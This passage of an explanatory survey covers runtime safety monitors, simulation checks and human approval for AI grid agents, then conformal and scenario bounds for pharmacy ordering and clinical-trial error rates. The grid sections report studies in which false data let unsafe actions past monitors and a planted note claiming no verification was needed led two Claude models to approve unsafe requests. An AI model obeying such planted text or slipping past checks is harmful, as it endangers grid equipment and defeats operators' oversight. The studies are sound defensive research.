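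Simplex protects only against faults in the main controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the monitor and backup controller must both run correctly in every control cycle, so an operating system crash that stops either one ends the guarantee. This is a good reason not to run the monitor and backup controller on the same computer as the AI system.

### Agents that test their plans in simulation

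Language-model agents for grids mostly use a simpler safeguard, which is to simulate an action before carrying it out. *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among five agents. One reads the state of the grid and lists violations, such as overloaded lines. A language-model planner proposes switching, battery use or cuts in demand. An executor applies the plan to a copy of the grid in a power-flow program, and a validator checks whether the violations are gone and no new ones have appeared. If the plan didn't help, the validator restores the copy to its earlier state and the planner tries again. The fifth agent writes a summary.

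Zhang and colleagues tested the system on grids with 14, 30 and 69 buses and up to 29 violations at once. It resolved every scenario with four of the six language models they tried, and 63% and 44% of scenarios with the two smallest. These figures measure how often repairs succeeded. The researchers don't report how many unsafe plans the validator passed or how many safe ones it blocked. The rollback exists only in the simulation, and undoing a plan on the real grid takes time, as in the line example.

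Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, puts the check outside the agent and states exactly what it guarantees. The agent can't operate any equipment directly. A separate program takes each proposed action, runs a DC power-flow calculation and releases the action only if the grid stays connected and all lines, generators and demand cuts stay within their limits. No released action can then lead to a violation, provided three things are true:

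- Every action passes through the check.
- The equipment carries out only released actions.
- The calculation exactly predicts the quantities that the limits apply to.

Rafy tested this on a 14-bus grid with 1,000 proposals. Half simulated an agent influenced by malicious text planted in the documents it reads. A random generator stood in for the language model, and 421 of those 500 proposals were unsafe. The check released none of the 421, blocked no safe proposals and typically took 0.18 milliseconds. Checking only the command's format would have released all 421.

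As Rafy acknowledges, the perfect score shows only that the program follows its own rule, because the test used the same model to label actions as unsafe. In the inequality P(H) ≤ ε + δ, ε is zero and all the risk is in δ. A second experiment therefore introduced errors into the model. When load measurements were off by up to 20%, the check accepted 5.6% of unsafe actions. When the true line ratings were 20% lower than in the model, it accepted 30%, and even a 5% error in the ratings led it to accept 10%. The rating errors had a larger effect because they were all in the same direction, while the load errors partly cancelled out.

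A margin can compensate for this error if engineers can bound it. If ratings are at most 20% too high, checking flows against 80% of each rating restores the guarantee. However, the check will also block safe actions that load a correctly rated line to between 80% and 100% of its rating.

### One simulation compared with a proof over all states

A simulation check establishes that a particular action is safe in a particular model, starting from an estimate of the grid's current state. The proofs for power-flow networks were much stronger because they covered every demand in a range, but their bounds were too loose to use on large grids. The simulation check avoids that problem because it covers only the current situation, and it can use the grid's current layout.

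Rafy's rule is weaker than the Simplex condition because it requires the next state to be within limits but doesn't require it to be recoverable. A series of admitted actions could lead to a state where every line is within its rating but no available action can prevent an overload when demand rises. When an action is rejected, the system does nothing and calls an operator or another controller. Doing nothing is a safe backup only if the grid's current state is safe. If a line is already overloaded, a monitor that rejects every proposed remedy leaves it overloaded.

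To survive equipment failures, a grid must stay within limits even after losing a line. Testing for this multiplies the number of simulations, so an agent may have to choose which ones to run. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents choose. Its test grid has 39 buses and a total of 46 lines and transformers, which gives 1,035 possible double outages. Each agent could simulate up to 80 of them and had to report the 20 most severe.

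A simple rule that starts with outages of the most heavily loaded lines found 52% of the worst 20 cases. The best of four language models, GPT-5.5, found 30% on average, with large differences between runs. Random choice found 8%. A computer can easily simulate all 1,035 cases on a grid this small, so the limit of 80 represents the constraint on larger grids, where 10,000 lines would give about 50 million pairs. An agent that has checked 80 pairs has no basis for declaring the other 955 safe. The researchers penalise "false-safe" conclusions, where an agent leaves out a dangerous case or reports it without a simulation to support the claim.

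Both studies use DC power flow, so they leave out voltage problems, which caused the Iberian blackout. They also model only the state the grid settles into, not how it gets there. A companion benchmark, *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026), covers grid dynamics but describes using agents for such studies as still at an early stage.

### False measurements

An operator can't measure everything on a grid, so a program called a state estimator estimates the rest from the available measurements, forecasts and equipment records. If the agent and the monitor both use its estimate, a false measurement causes the same error in both, and their agreement is no evidence that the action is safe. A second language model that reviews the agent's plan has the same weakness if it uses the same data.

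Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, measures how much this matters on a test grid with 123 buses and 26 solar installations. An agent asks to let some of the installations export more power. This raises the voltage, which must stay below 1.05 times its nominal value. An ordinary check simulates the request from the grid's estimated state and runs standard bad-data tests, which look for measurements that are inconsistent with each other. False data can pass those tests if they are consistent with the grid's equations.

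Xia's alternative also uses smart meter readings, which arrive through a separate channel. The program picks the four metered points where it expects the request to raise the voltage most. At each one, it adds the predicted rise to the meter reading and requires the sum to be at most 1.05. It then applies a quarter or half of the request as a trial step and compares the grid's response with the prediction.

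The meter check gives a worst-case bound that doesn't depend on the false data. If a meter reads at most 0.3% too low and the prediction is at most 0.1% too small, the voltage at that point can't exceed 1.054. The bound covers only points with a meter reading, and it holds only if the attacker can't influence the predicted rise.

The table shows the share of requests that each check got wrong. In the second column, the attacker falsified the data from the solar installations. In the third, the records listed an installation on the wrong one of the grid's three phases.

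| Check | Unsafe requests approved, false data | Unsafe requests approved, wrong records | Safe requests rejected, no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 100% | 43% | 2% |
| Simulation and bad-data tests | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| The same with a 0.5% margin | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| The same with a 1% margin | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Simulation, bad-data tests and four meters | 3% | 28% | 21% |
| The same with a trial step | 3% | 12% | 22% |

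Margins performed badly because Xia chose requests that would bring the voltage close to the limit. The meters help less when the records are wrong, because the program uses the same records to tell which phase a meter is on. Xia also tried feeding the same four readings into the state estimator instead of checking them directly, and set both methods to reject equally many safe requests. The estimator, which averaged the true readings with the false ones, approved 32% of unsafe requests, while the direct check approved 8%.

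The 3% figure comes from 147 unsafe requests, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3% to 7.3%. It applies only to attacks designed against the ordinary check. When the attacker targeted the new check, 87% of unsafe requests got through, because one input to the predicted rise still came from the falsified data. Xia replaced that input with the operator's own settings, which reduced this to 20%. That would still be too high for even the lowest safety integrity level, and a more inventive attacker might get more than 20% through.

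Xia also tested three Claude models as agents that could read the meters but had no external check on their actions. The models usually compared the estimate with meter readings without being told to. When they were given false data, none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests caused a violation. Xia puts the upper limit on their failure rate at 2.1%. But the 174 requests reuse the same 29 grid situations, and 29 independent successes would only support an upper limit of about 10%.

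The agents' caution was also easy to undermine. When the data included a note that verification wasn't required, two of the three models approved a total of three unsafe requests. Xia's check blocked all three when applied to the agents' decisions. In another experiment, two of the models could call the check as a tool and did so in 93% to 100% of cases. Making the check compulsory didn't reduce violations, because nearly all of them came from requests that the check had wrongly approved.

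### Several agents at once

Two actions can each pass a simulation check and still be unsafe together. Suppose a line has 10 MW to spare, and two agents each propose an action that adds 7 MW to it. If both checks use the same snapshot of the grid, both pass, and the line ends up 4 MW over its rating.

One solution is to send all actions through a single monitor that handles them in turn and includes each released action in the next calculation. Another is to divide the spare capacity in advance, with 5 MW for each agent. The agents then don't have to wait for each other, but the monitor must block a single 7 MW action that would have been safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set such limits over time, which is to shrink the set of recoverable states by the fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the length of a time step.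 With several agents, that rate must include what the others might do in the same step.

Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* that small errors in one agent's output can spread through the others. A monitor that checks the final action against the physics of the grid catches such an error no matter which agent made it, unless the error is also in the monitor's own data.

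### The cost of blocking safe actions

Xia's full check rejects 22% of safe requests. If 1% of requests are unsafe, then out of every 1,000 the check rejects about 10 unsafe ones and 218 safe ones, so roughly 96% of its rejections are false alarms. An operator who has to review every rejection will soon expect the next one to be a false alarm.

The burden should be lower in practice, because every request in the test was close to the limit. Without the trial step, the meter check rejected 56% of safe requests within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% away from it. Xia therefore suggests using it only when the predicted margin is small. Reducing the meters' fixed error from 0.5% to 0.1% also cut false rejections from 36% to 9%.

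Relying on careful agents also leaves some safe solar power unused. With no outside check, the Claude models allowed only 68% to 76% of the extra solar power that was safe to release, while Xia's check allowed 96% when a simple program made the requests.

Speed is another limit, because requested meter readings take minutes to arrive. That is acceptable for a decision about solar exports but too slow for a voltage rise like the one before the Iberian blackout.

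If a Simplex system intervenes often, the backup controller runs the grid much of the time and the operator loses the benefit of the better controller. Rapid switching between the two is also undesirable, so Damare and colleagues' design returns control to the neural network only when the system looks likely to stay recoverable for several periods.

### Does a human approver add a bound?

Many designs leave the final decision to a person. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes a control-room assistant that needs a single-use approval token for every action that changes something. Each token is valid for only one user, session, tool and set of arguments, and the system logs each approval. The design is based on the EU AI Act's human oversight requirement and the practice of leaving switching decisions to certified operators.

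The token can prove that someone approved this exact action, but not that the action was safe. The grid may also change between the simulation and the approval, so the simulation check should run again just before the action takes effect.

To quantify what the approver adds, let u be the share of proposals that are unsafe, m the share of those that the monitor misses, and q the probability that the operator approves an unsafe action that the monitor has missed. The probability that a proposal leads to an unsafe action is

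u × m × q.

If u is 1% and m is 3%, this is 0.0003q. Without evidence about the operator, we know only that q is at most 1, so the bound is three in 10,000, the same as with no operator. If q were at most 10%, the bound would be three in 100,000.

Measuring q, the chance that the operator fails to catch an unsafe action that the monitor missed, takes fewer tests than measuring the failure rate of a whole system. If an operator catches 29 out of 29 unsafe actions in a training simulator, q is below 10% with 95% confidence, and catching 299 out of 299 lowers that bound to 1%. But the test must use actions that the monitor misses, because the operator's record on obvious mistakes is weak evidence about q. These actions must also be as rare as in real work, because people pay closer attention when they know that many proposals are unsafe. If one proposal in 3,000 is unsafe and missed by the monitor,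 a test with 29 such actions needs about 87,000 proposals.

Neither Rafy nor Xia measured q, although both send rejected actions to an operator. Mylonas and colleagues include a human-approval mode in their benchmark but report no results for it.

When false data have misled the monitor, q may be close to 1, because the operator sees the same data on screen. An operator with other information, such as a phone call from a crew working on the line, could catch mistakes that no simulation would reveal. That is a good reason to keep a person involved, but it doesn't give a value for q.

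## Stock ordering with a bounded chance of running out

A hospital pharmacy that orders medicines once a week has far more time to decide than a grid controller, but it can't calculate next week's demand from the laws of physics. An AI system can forecast demand from past use, the season and the number of planned operations. The pharmacy then stocks the forecast amount plus a safety margin. The world model is statistical, so any limit on the chance of running out has to come from past data.

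A bound on the ordering rule holds whether the orders go straight to the supplier or first to a pharmacist for approval, as long as the pharmacist accepts every recommendation.

### Two measures of a shortage

Inventory managers measure shortages by the share of periods without a stockout, or by the fill rate, which is the share of demand met from stock. Suppose one pharmacy needs 100 vials of a medicine every week and is one vial short in 10 weeks of the year. It has no stockout in 81% of weeks, and its fill rate is 99.8%. A second pharmacy runs short only once, when an outbreak raises weekly demand from 100 vials to 500 and it has 120 in stock. It has no stockout in 98% of weeks, but its fill rate is 93%, and it is 380 vials short in the week of the outbreak.

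A limit on the probability of a stockout is easier to prove than a fill rate, because each week counts only as a success or a failure. But the second pharmacy could meet a specification of "at most a 5% chance of a stockout in any week" while the first fails it.

Companies often derive the limit from costs. If each missing unit costs b and each leftover unit costs h, the cheapest policy is to order enough stock to meet demand with probability b/(b + h), known as the critical fractile. A 5% limit therefore suits a medicine for which a missing dose costs 19 times as much as a leftover one.

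### A safety margin from past forecast errors

Split conformal prediction turns any forecast into a stock level with a limit on the stockout probability. The pharmacy trains its forecaster on one part of its data and sets another part aside. For each of the n weeks set aside, it calculates the error, which is demand minus the forecast. For a limit α, it then stocks

forecast + the k-th smallest error, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

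With 99 weeks and a limit of 5%, k is 95.

The proof only involves counting. Rank next week's error together with the other 99, from smallest to largest. If the weeks are comparable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The pharmacy runs out only if the new error ranks 96th or higher, which has a 5 in 100 chance. The proof doesn't depend on the forecaster's accuracy, but a bad forecaster makes larger errors, so the pharmacy holds more stock.

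A 5% limit allows an average of 2.6 stockouts a year. For a medicine that patients can't do without, the limit might be 0.01%. The formula then needs at least 9,999 comparable weeks, or about 192 years, and the pharmacy has to stock enough to cover the largest error in that period. With fewer weeks, k is larger than n and the formula gives an infinite order. About 200 hospitals could supply that many weeks of data in a year, but the data wouldn't be independent, because a bad flu season would raise demand at all of them together.

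The 5% is also an average over all the records a pharmacy might have collected, and a real pharmacy has only one. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact formula for how much the true stockout probability varies between records. With 99 weeks of data, that probability is above 5% for about 44% of records and above 9% for about one in 20.

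### Adding a confidence level

The scenario approach limits the chance of having an unlucky record. It picks the cheapest decision that would have worked in every one of m sampled weeks. For a single safety margin, this means covering the largest past error. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, give the general formula. With one decision variable, the probability that the true stockout risk exceeds ε is at most

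(1 − ε)^m.

The chance that demand in all m weeks stayed below a level it exceeds with probability ε is (1 − ε)^m. For a 5% limit at confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶, 0.95^m must be at most one in a million, which takes 270 weeks, or a little over five years.

Higher confidence of meeting the stockout limit requires more stock. Covering the largest of 270 errors gives an average stockout probability of 1/271, or 0.4%, so the pharmacy usually holds much more than a 5% limit requires. With 99 weeks of errors, covering the largest meets the 5% limit with 99.4% confidence, while covering the 95th smallest meets it with about 56%.

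O'Sullivan and colleagues show that the conformal rule is a scenario problem in which the pharmacy first discards some of the largest errors. If it discards r of the m errors and the problem has d decision variables, the average risk is at most (r + d)/(m + 1). With one decision variable, discarding four of the 99 errors gives a bound of 5/100, the same 5% as before.

Limiting the chance of running out of any product takes more data when there are more products. Suppose a pharmacy stocks ten medicines and keeps enough of each to meet its highest weekly demand on record. It can run out in a new week only if demand for at least one medicine sets a record. Among 200 comparable weeks, at most ten can hold a record, one for each medicine, so the chance that the newest week holds one is at most 10/200. Keeping the chance of running out of any of the ten to 5% therefore takes 199 past weeks of data,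 compared with 19 for one medicine.

The scenario approach requires independent samples from one distribution, which is slightly stricter than what conformal prediction needs. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) also assumes that some decision satisfies every sampled constraint. A pharmacy with a small refrigerator may have no such decision, because the stock needed to meet the highest recorded demand for ten refrigerated medicines might not fit.

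### Allowing for demand that the records lack

Distributionally robust optimisation looks for a decision that works for every demand distribution close to the recorded one. The usual measure of closeness is the Wasserstein distance. If we picture two distributions as piles of earth, the Wasserstein distance is the average distance the earth in one pile has to travel to form the other. All distributions within distance ρ of the recorded one form a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ.

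Suppose a pharmacy has records for 100 weeks, and the five highest demands were 180, 175, 170, 168 and 167 vials. Each week carries 1% of the probability. In the worst distribution in the ball, the highest of these demands have moved just past the stock level s. To keep the stockout probability at 5% or less, moving all five has to use up the whole radius:

(5s − 860)/100 ≥ ρ.

With a radius of 2 vials, s is 212. The conformal rule without a forecast would stock 167.

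The extra stock protects against some events that the records don't contain. An epidemic that raised demand from 100 to 200 vials in 5% of weeks would change the distribution by a distance of 5. A radius of 5 covers this and brings the stock level to 272. However, someone has to choose the radius. *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Approach to Quick Response Models under Demand Uncertainty* (2025) includes a theorem for a radius that gives a stated confidence level, but this only allows for random variation in the sample, not for how bad the next epidemic will be.

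Robust methods more often limit the expected cost than the stockout probability. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) explains that the profit will be at least the calculated worst case if the true distribution is in the ball. When demand has no upper limit, the average distance used above raises the worst-case cost of every order by the same amount, so the cheapest order is the same as it would be without protection. The quick-response paper avoids this by using squared distances.

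A robust order can also be well below the highest possible demand. According to *A Shrinkage Path Heuristic for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), if demand can't exceed U, the order approaches the critical fractile times U as the radius grows, provided the warehouse has room. With a maximum demand of 500 vials and a critical fractile of 95%, that limit is 475 vials, so a shortage of up to 25 is still possible. This happens because the method balances the cost of shortages against the cost of leftovers.

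### When next week is unlike the past

The conformal proof assumes exchangeability, which means shuffling the weeks would not change the probability of any sequence of errors. Demand for medicines usually violates this assumption because it rises in winter, changes when doctors adopt a new treatment, and stays high for weeks once an outbreak begins. A good forecaster removes some of these patterns from the errors, but rarely all of them.

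Even if the 5% limit holds over the year, the risk may be concentrated in part of it. If all 2.6 expected stockouts fall in the 13 weeks of winter, the chance of a stockout in a winter week is 20%. The pharmacy can calibrate winter separately, and Yang and colleagues prove that their method works for such groups if they are defined in advance. A 5% limit for winter requires data from at least 19 winter weeks, so the pharmacy needs two winters of data.

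The records may also understate demand, because a pharmacy that logs only what it dispenses doesn't record the requests it turned down. Its largest errors then look smaller than they were, and the margin for the next week is too low.

Adaptive conformal methods correct the margin after each week. In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed updating the working limit αₜ by the rule

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(0.05 − errₜ),

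where errₜ is 1 after a stockout and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.01, a stockout lowers αₜ from 5% to 4.05%, which increases the margin, and 19 weeks without a stockout bring it back to 5%.

This gives a guarantee without any assumption about demand. If αₜ falls below zero, the rule orders unlimited stock, so there can't be another stockout until it rises again. It therefore never falls below −0.0095. Adding up the updates over T weeks shows that the number of stockouts is at most

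0.05T + 5.95.

Over ten years that is 31 stockouts in 520 weeks, or 6%. The limit for a single year is eight, and the rule allows several in a row. It bounds the long-run average but not the probability of a stockout next week. The proof also requires that the pharmacy can get unlimited stock when the rule calls for it, which no real pharmacy can do.

Weighted conformal methods give more weight to recent weeks, or to weeks with conditions similar to the coming one. If the pharmacy knows exactly how conditions have changed, for example that a ward has doubled its share of elderly patients, suitable weights can restore the 5% limit. Otherwise the limit becomes 5% plus a term for how far demand has drifted, which nobody can observe directly. Weighting also reduces the effective amount of data. If each week counts 5% less than the one after it, even an endless record is equivalent to only 19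 equally weighted weeks, the minimum for a 5% limit.

### Forecasts, learned policies and simple rules

*Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (Zhao, Jiang and Qi, 2026) combines conformal margins with robust optimisation and reports better reliability and lower costs in a case study of an online grocer. The largest gains, 23% to 98% over two other robust methods, come from a knapsack problem, a standard exercise in choosing items under a budget, and not from inventory. The paper also finds that using a second model to predict the size of the forecast error can worsen results, because that model adds its own noise.

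Their method can also account for the size of a shortage. The user sets an acceptable cost as the target, and the program finds the decision with the smallest k such that the cost never exceeds the target by more than k times the forecast error. If k is €20 per vial and 95% of errors are below 30 vials, the cost exceeds the target by more than €600 at most 5% of the time.

Reinforcement learning can train a neural network to place orders. If demand follows a known distribution, a program can calculate that network's stockout probability exactly. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) did this for platelets, a blood product that expires after about five days, using a demand model based on a Dutch blood bank. The program listed every state the trained network could reach and the probability of each transition. It found 5,209 states, compared with almost 1.7 million in the full model. The probability of running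 out within 100 days was 2.9%.

That figure is exact within the model, but it isn't a good result. Gross also calculated the best possible policy for the full model, under which the probability of running out was about 3 in 10 billion. In about half of the network's stockouts, stock never fell to a low level beforehand, so a person watching for low stock would have had no warning.

The specification is also weaker than it looks. In Gross's equations, new deliveries arrive in the same step that subtracts the day's demand, and a stockout means no units remain after that step. So a day when patients needed more platelets than the bank had doesn't count as a stockout if a delivery came that night. The model also caps daily demand at 20 units. Without the cap, demand would exceed 20 on about one Wednesday in 10,000. That is far more likely than the 3 in 10 billion for the best policy, so δ is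 much larger than ε in the inequality P(H) ≤ ε + δ.

Other learned policies have also performed worse than simple rules. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) tests safe reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to earn rewards while respecting constraints. In its inventory problem, a rule that orders a fixed quantity whenever stock falls to a threshold earned a reward of 10,949, within 3% of the optimum of 11,266. The best learned policy earned about 7,600. One learned policy broke no constraints in ten test episodes but earned a reward of −14,387.

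Constraints on the wrong quantity don't prevent shortages. *Constrained Deep Inventory Management Using Forward-Backward SDEs* (2026) describes a controller for 50 products with an added layer that adjusts orders to meet per-product and warehouse-wide limits. In one experiment, the fill rate was only 56%.

Alibaba took a more conservative approach. *DeepStock* (2026) reports that its algorithm, which steers a neural network towards the classical rule of ordering up to a target level, handled replenishment for all products on the company's consumer platform as of October 2025. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that, compared with a simulation of the old system, the full rollout shortened the time goods spend in stock by one to two days without increasing the share of days that end out of stock. The algorithm's objective penalises stockouts, treating one percentage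 point as equivalent to about two days of storage time, but sets no upper limit on them.

### Language models that place orders

A language model can use information that a formula ignores, such as a product description that mentions swimwear. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard ordering formula with three language models on 1,320 ordering problems. Each method's score was its profit as a share of an optimistic upper bound on profit. The formula scored 0.445, and Gemini 3 Flash alone scored 0.494. The best method, in which Gemini saw the formula's recommendation and could override it, scored 0.538.

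The formula did worst when deliveries were unreliable. In a third of the problems, each order was equally likely to arrive after one, two or three periods or never. The formula scored 0.154 because it assumed a fixed delivery time and counted lost orders as still on their way. The model given the formula's output scored 0.385, since it could often infer that an order was lost.

Neither the formula nor the model alone kept to a target, though. Baek and colleagues set critical fractiles of 50%, 80% and 95% and measured how often each method had stock left over. As the target rose from 50% to 95%, this share rose from 47% to 60% for the formula, but only from 74% to 76% for the model alone. Delivery delays make an exact match impossible, but a hospital that set the model a 95% target would still have run out in about a quarter of the periods, so stating a limit in the prompt is not enough to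 enforce it.

In a classroom trial with 69 participants, people who saw the model's advice and reasoning before deciding scored 0.534, while the model alone scored 0.482 on the same three problems. This is evidence that human judgement can add profit, but it doesn't bound how often people approve a bad order.

### From one store to a supply chain

Setting a separate limit for each stage of a supply chain does not guarantee that every stage will have enough stock in the same planning cycle. Yang and colleagues simulated three stages, from the store that serves customers back to the supplier, and required all three to have enough stock in 81.8% of cycles. Margins calibrated separately for each stage missed this target by 4.7 percentage points. The researchers' method calibrates each stage only on past cycles in which the earlier stages had enough stock, and uses new data for each one. It reached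 82.0% and cost 5.5% less than dividing the permitted risk among the stages.

Longer chains are more likely to run short of data. In about two thirds of the runs with ten stages and 300 past cycles, at least one stage had too few cases for the method to set a finite stock level. The guarantee also assumes that planning cycles are independent, but in a real warehouse, stock left over from one week changes the next order. In a test that used bike rentals in chronological order as a stand-in for demand, the method cut costs by 17% to 22% compared with uncorrected forecasts but fell slightly short of some targets. Rentals, too, are an incomplete record of demand, because they leave out people who wanted a bike when none was available.

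Ordering rules also create variation of their own. Suppose a pharmacy keeps a target stock of L times its average weekly demand over the last p weeks. Each week it orders what it used plus any change in the target. If weekly demand varies independently, the variance of its orders is

(1 + L/p)² + (L/p)²

times the variance of demand. With L = 2 and p = 4, that is 2.5. The distributor sees only the orders, bases its own forecasts on them and passes even larger swings to the manufacturer. This is called the bullwhip effect. It also undermines the distributor's conformal margin, because a change in the pharmacy's software changes the distribution of the distributor's demand.

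Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, studied the effect in the Beer Game, a teaching exercise in which a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory each place weekly orders. They put a language model in each role and ran the same 25 weeks 30 times. The table shows the chain's total cost.

| Agents | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation as share of average |
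|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending cap | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B trained on the experience of all four roles | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Unmodified Qwen-3 4B agents ran the supply chain at 77% lower cost than teams of students. But runs with identical customer demand still varied, solely because of the agents, and the variation grew from the retailer to the factory. Taking a majority vote over 100 answers for each order didn't help. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lack a stable ordering policy, so repeated sampling reproduces the same mistakes.

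The spending cap is a runtime monitor that limits each agent's total spending to twice total customer demand. It takes almost no compute, but it only blocks orders that are too large, so it doesn't prevent shortages caused by orders that are too small. A cap that is too tight could even cause a shortage during an epidemic. Further runs could also exceed the highest costs in the table. Using the scenario formula, we can conclude from 30 runs only that, with 95% confidence, at most 9.5% of further runs would do so, and only if demand follows the same pattern.

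*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) also finds that teams of identical language-model agents amplify orders, although their orders vary less than those of human players.

### Data that firms keep to themselves

Sharing information reduces the bullwhip effect. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes a 2006 experiment in which Croson and Donohue let players see each other's inventory, which made the swings smaller but didn't eliminate them. In the trials by Long and colleagues, telling every agent the current customer demand cut costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model.

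Real firms have reasons not to share data, since stock levels and orders can reveal their customers and bargaining position. The trained agents in the table share one model that learned from all four roles. When Long and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's costs alone, the chain did worse than with untrained agents. Yang and colleagues' method also needs shared data, because each stage must know in which past cycles the earlier stages had enough stock.

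Firms could instead share only their bounds. The probability that at least one firm in a chain fails is at most the sum of the firms' bounds, even if the failures are related. For a chain of ten firms and a total bound of 5%, each firm would need a bound of 0.5%, which takes at least 199 comparable weeks of data with the conformal rule. Each firm's bound would also have to cover its deliveries, and someone would have to audit the data behind it, because a firm could win business by claiming a smaller bound than its records support.

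Firms also change their behaviour when stock is scarce. Suppose a distributor has only 40 bags of fluid per hospital and fills the same percentage of every order. If each hospital needs 100 bags, one of them can get that many by ordering 250, as long as the others don't do the same. If all of them order 250, each still gets 40. The distributor's records now show demand at two and a half times its true level, and a forecaster trained on them will order too much once the shortage is over. Past data can't be used to predict this inflation if it was collected when firms had no reason to inflate their orders.

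### The intravenous fluid shortage of 2024

In late September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded a North Carolina factory where the medical supplier Baxter made about 60% of the intravenous fluids used in the United States. Baxter at first limited many customers to 40% of their usual orders, and some hospitals postponed operations.

The assumption that ordered stock arrives failed. Consider a hospital that uses 100 bags a week and starts each week with 125, a margin of 25 based on its past forecast errors. If deliveries fall to 40 bags, it starts the second week with 65 and runs out, even though its demand forecast was right. Treating late and missing deliveries as part of the forecast error would help with ordinary delays, but a hospital's records may contain no week in which most of the country's supply stopped.

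A second supplier, like a second separately written program, protects less than it seems to if both can fail for the same reason. Suppose each of two suppliers misses deliveries in 2% of weeks, and half of those failures come from a factory that supplies both with an ingredient. Both then miss deliveries in at least 1% of weeks, compared with 0.04% if their failures were independent. Even fully separate suppliers would have struggled to replace a factory with 60% of the market, because every customer turned to them at once.

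Hurricane Maria had already caused a shortage of such fluids in 2017, when it disrupted Baxter's factories in Puerto Rico. Two shortages in seven years show that a limit of 0.01% per week would have been far too optimistic, but they are too few to estimate how often shortages will occur or how long they will last. A planner can still guarantee supply within a chosen scenario. To get through ten weeks with deliveries at 40%, the hospital in the example needs 600 extra bags. It has to buy them before the shortage starts, because if every hospital orders extra bags once it has started, the shortage gets worse.

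## False-positive rates in clinical trials that use AI

Regulators normally expect a confirmatory trial, the kind that supports an application to sell a medicine, to keep its Type I error rate at or below 2.5%. This rate is the probability of concluding that a treatment works when it does not. Statisticians also write the limit as 5% two-sided, because a two-sided test allows 2.5% for a false finding of benefit and 2.5% for a false finding of harm.

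Suppose a trial gives a drug to half of its patients at random and a placebo to the rest. Let Z be the difference between the groups' average outcomes divided by its standard error. If the drug has no effect and the trial is large, Z exceeds 1.96 with a probability of 2.5%, so the company may claim success only if Z is above 1.96. This probability comes from the random assignment, so calculating it doesn't require understanding the disease.

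The 2.5% limit on false positives applies only to trials of drugs that don't work, so the share of positive results that are false can be much higher. If 100 out of 1,000 tested drugs work and trials detect 90% of those, there are 90 true positives and about 22 false ones (2.5% of the other 900), so about one positive result in five is false.

### How a second look breaks the limit

The threshold of 1.96 assumes a single analysis. Suppose the company also analyses the data halfway through and stops if Z is already above 1.96 or below −1.96. Each analysis has a two-sided error rate of 5%. The second analysis includes all the patients from the first, so the two values of Z have a correlation of 0.71, and the chance of at least one false positive is about 8.3%. If the two analyses used different patients, it would be 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. With five equally spaced analyses of the accumulating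 data, the chance is about 14%. An AI system that watches the data continuously and stops at the first significant result would produce a false positive in any trial that ran long enough.

*E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) warns that the Type I error (false-positive) rate can more than double if a trial adjusts its size to the effect seen so far and then uses a conventional analysis. The document is the US Food and Drug Administration's copy of a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common rules for medicines regulators.

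### AI predictions as a covariate

An AI system that makes its predictions before the trial has any results avoids this problem. Prognostic covariate adjustment (PROCOVA) is the best-established example. Yang (2026), in *Digital Twins for Clinical Development*, describes three steps:

1. Developers train a model on control patients from earlier studies to predict a patient's outcome without the new drug, then freeze it.
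2. The model gives each patient in the new trial a score S, using only data collected before treatment.
3. The analyst includes the score in a regression, such as Y = β₀ + τT + β₁S + error. Y is the outcome, T is 1 for patients on the drug and 0 for the others, and τ is the drug's effect.

A simpler version, which subtracts the score S from each patient's outcome Y, shows why a bad prediction can't raise the false-positive rate. If the drug has no effect, a patient's Y − S is the same in either group. Random assignment therefore gives neither group an advantage, even if the scores are nonsense. The regression also estimates how much weight to give the score, so a useless score gets a weight near zero.

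A good score removes differences between patients that have nothing to do with the drug. If its correlation with the outcome is ρ, the variance of the estimated effect falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value. A correlation of 0.5 would let a company run a trial with 750 patients instead of 1,000. The gains so far are smaller. Yang cites a reanalysis of AWARE, an Alzheimer's trial, in which the score cut unexplained variance by about 9% to 15%.

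In its *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted the method for trials with continuous outcomes, such as a memory score. EMA concluded that control of the Type I error doesn't depend on the choice or performance of the prediction model. This control is a large-sample result, with assumptions similar to those of other standard regression methods. EMA declined to qualify a procedure for building the model because the developer had explored only a few settings.

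A poor model can still make a trial miss a drug that works. Suppose a company expects a correlation of 0.5 and enrols enough patients for a 90% chance of detecting the drug's effect. If the correlation turns out to be 0.3, that chance drops to 84%, while the Type I error stays at 2.5%. EMA therefore advises companies to measure the correlation on data not used in training, and to allow for a lower value in the new trial.

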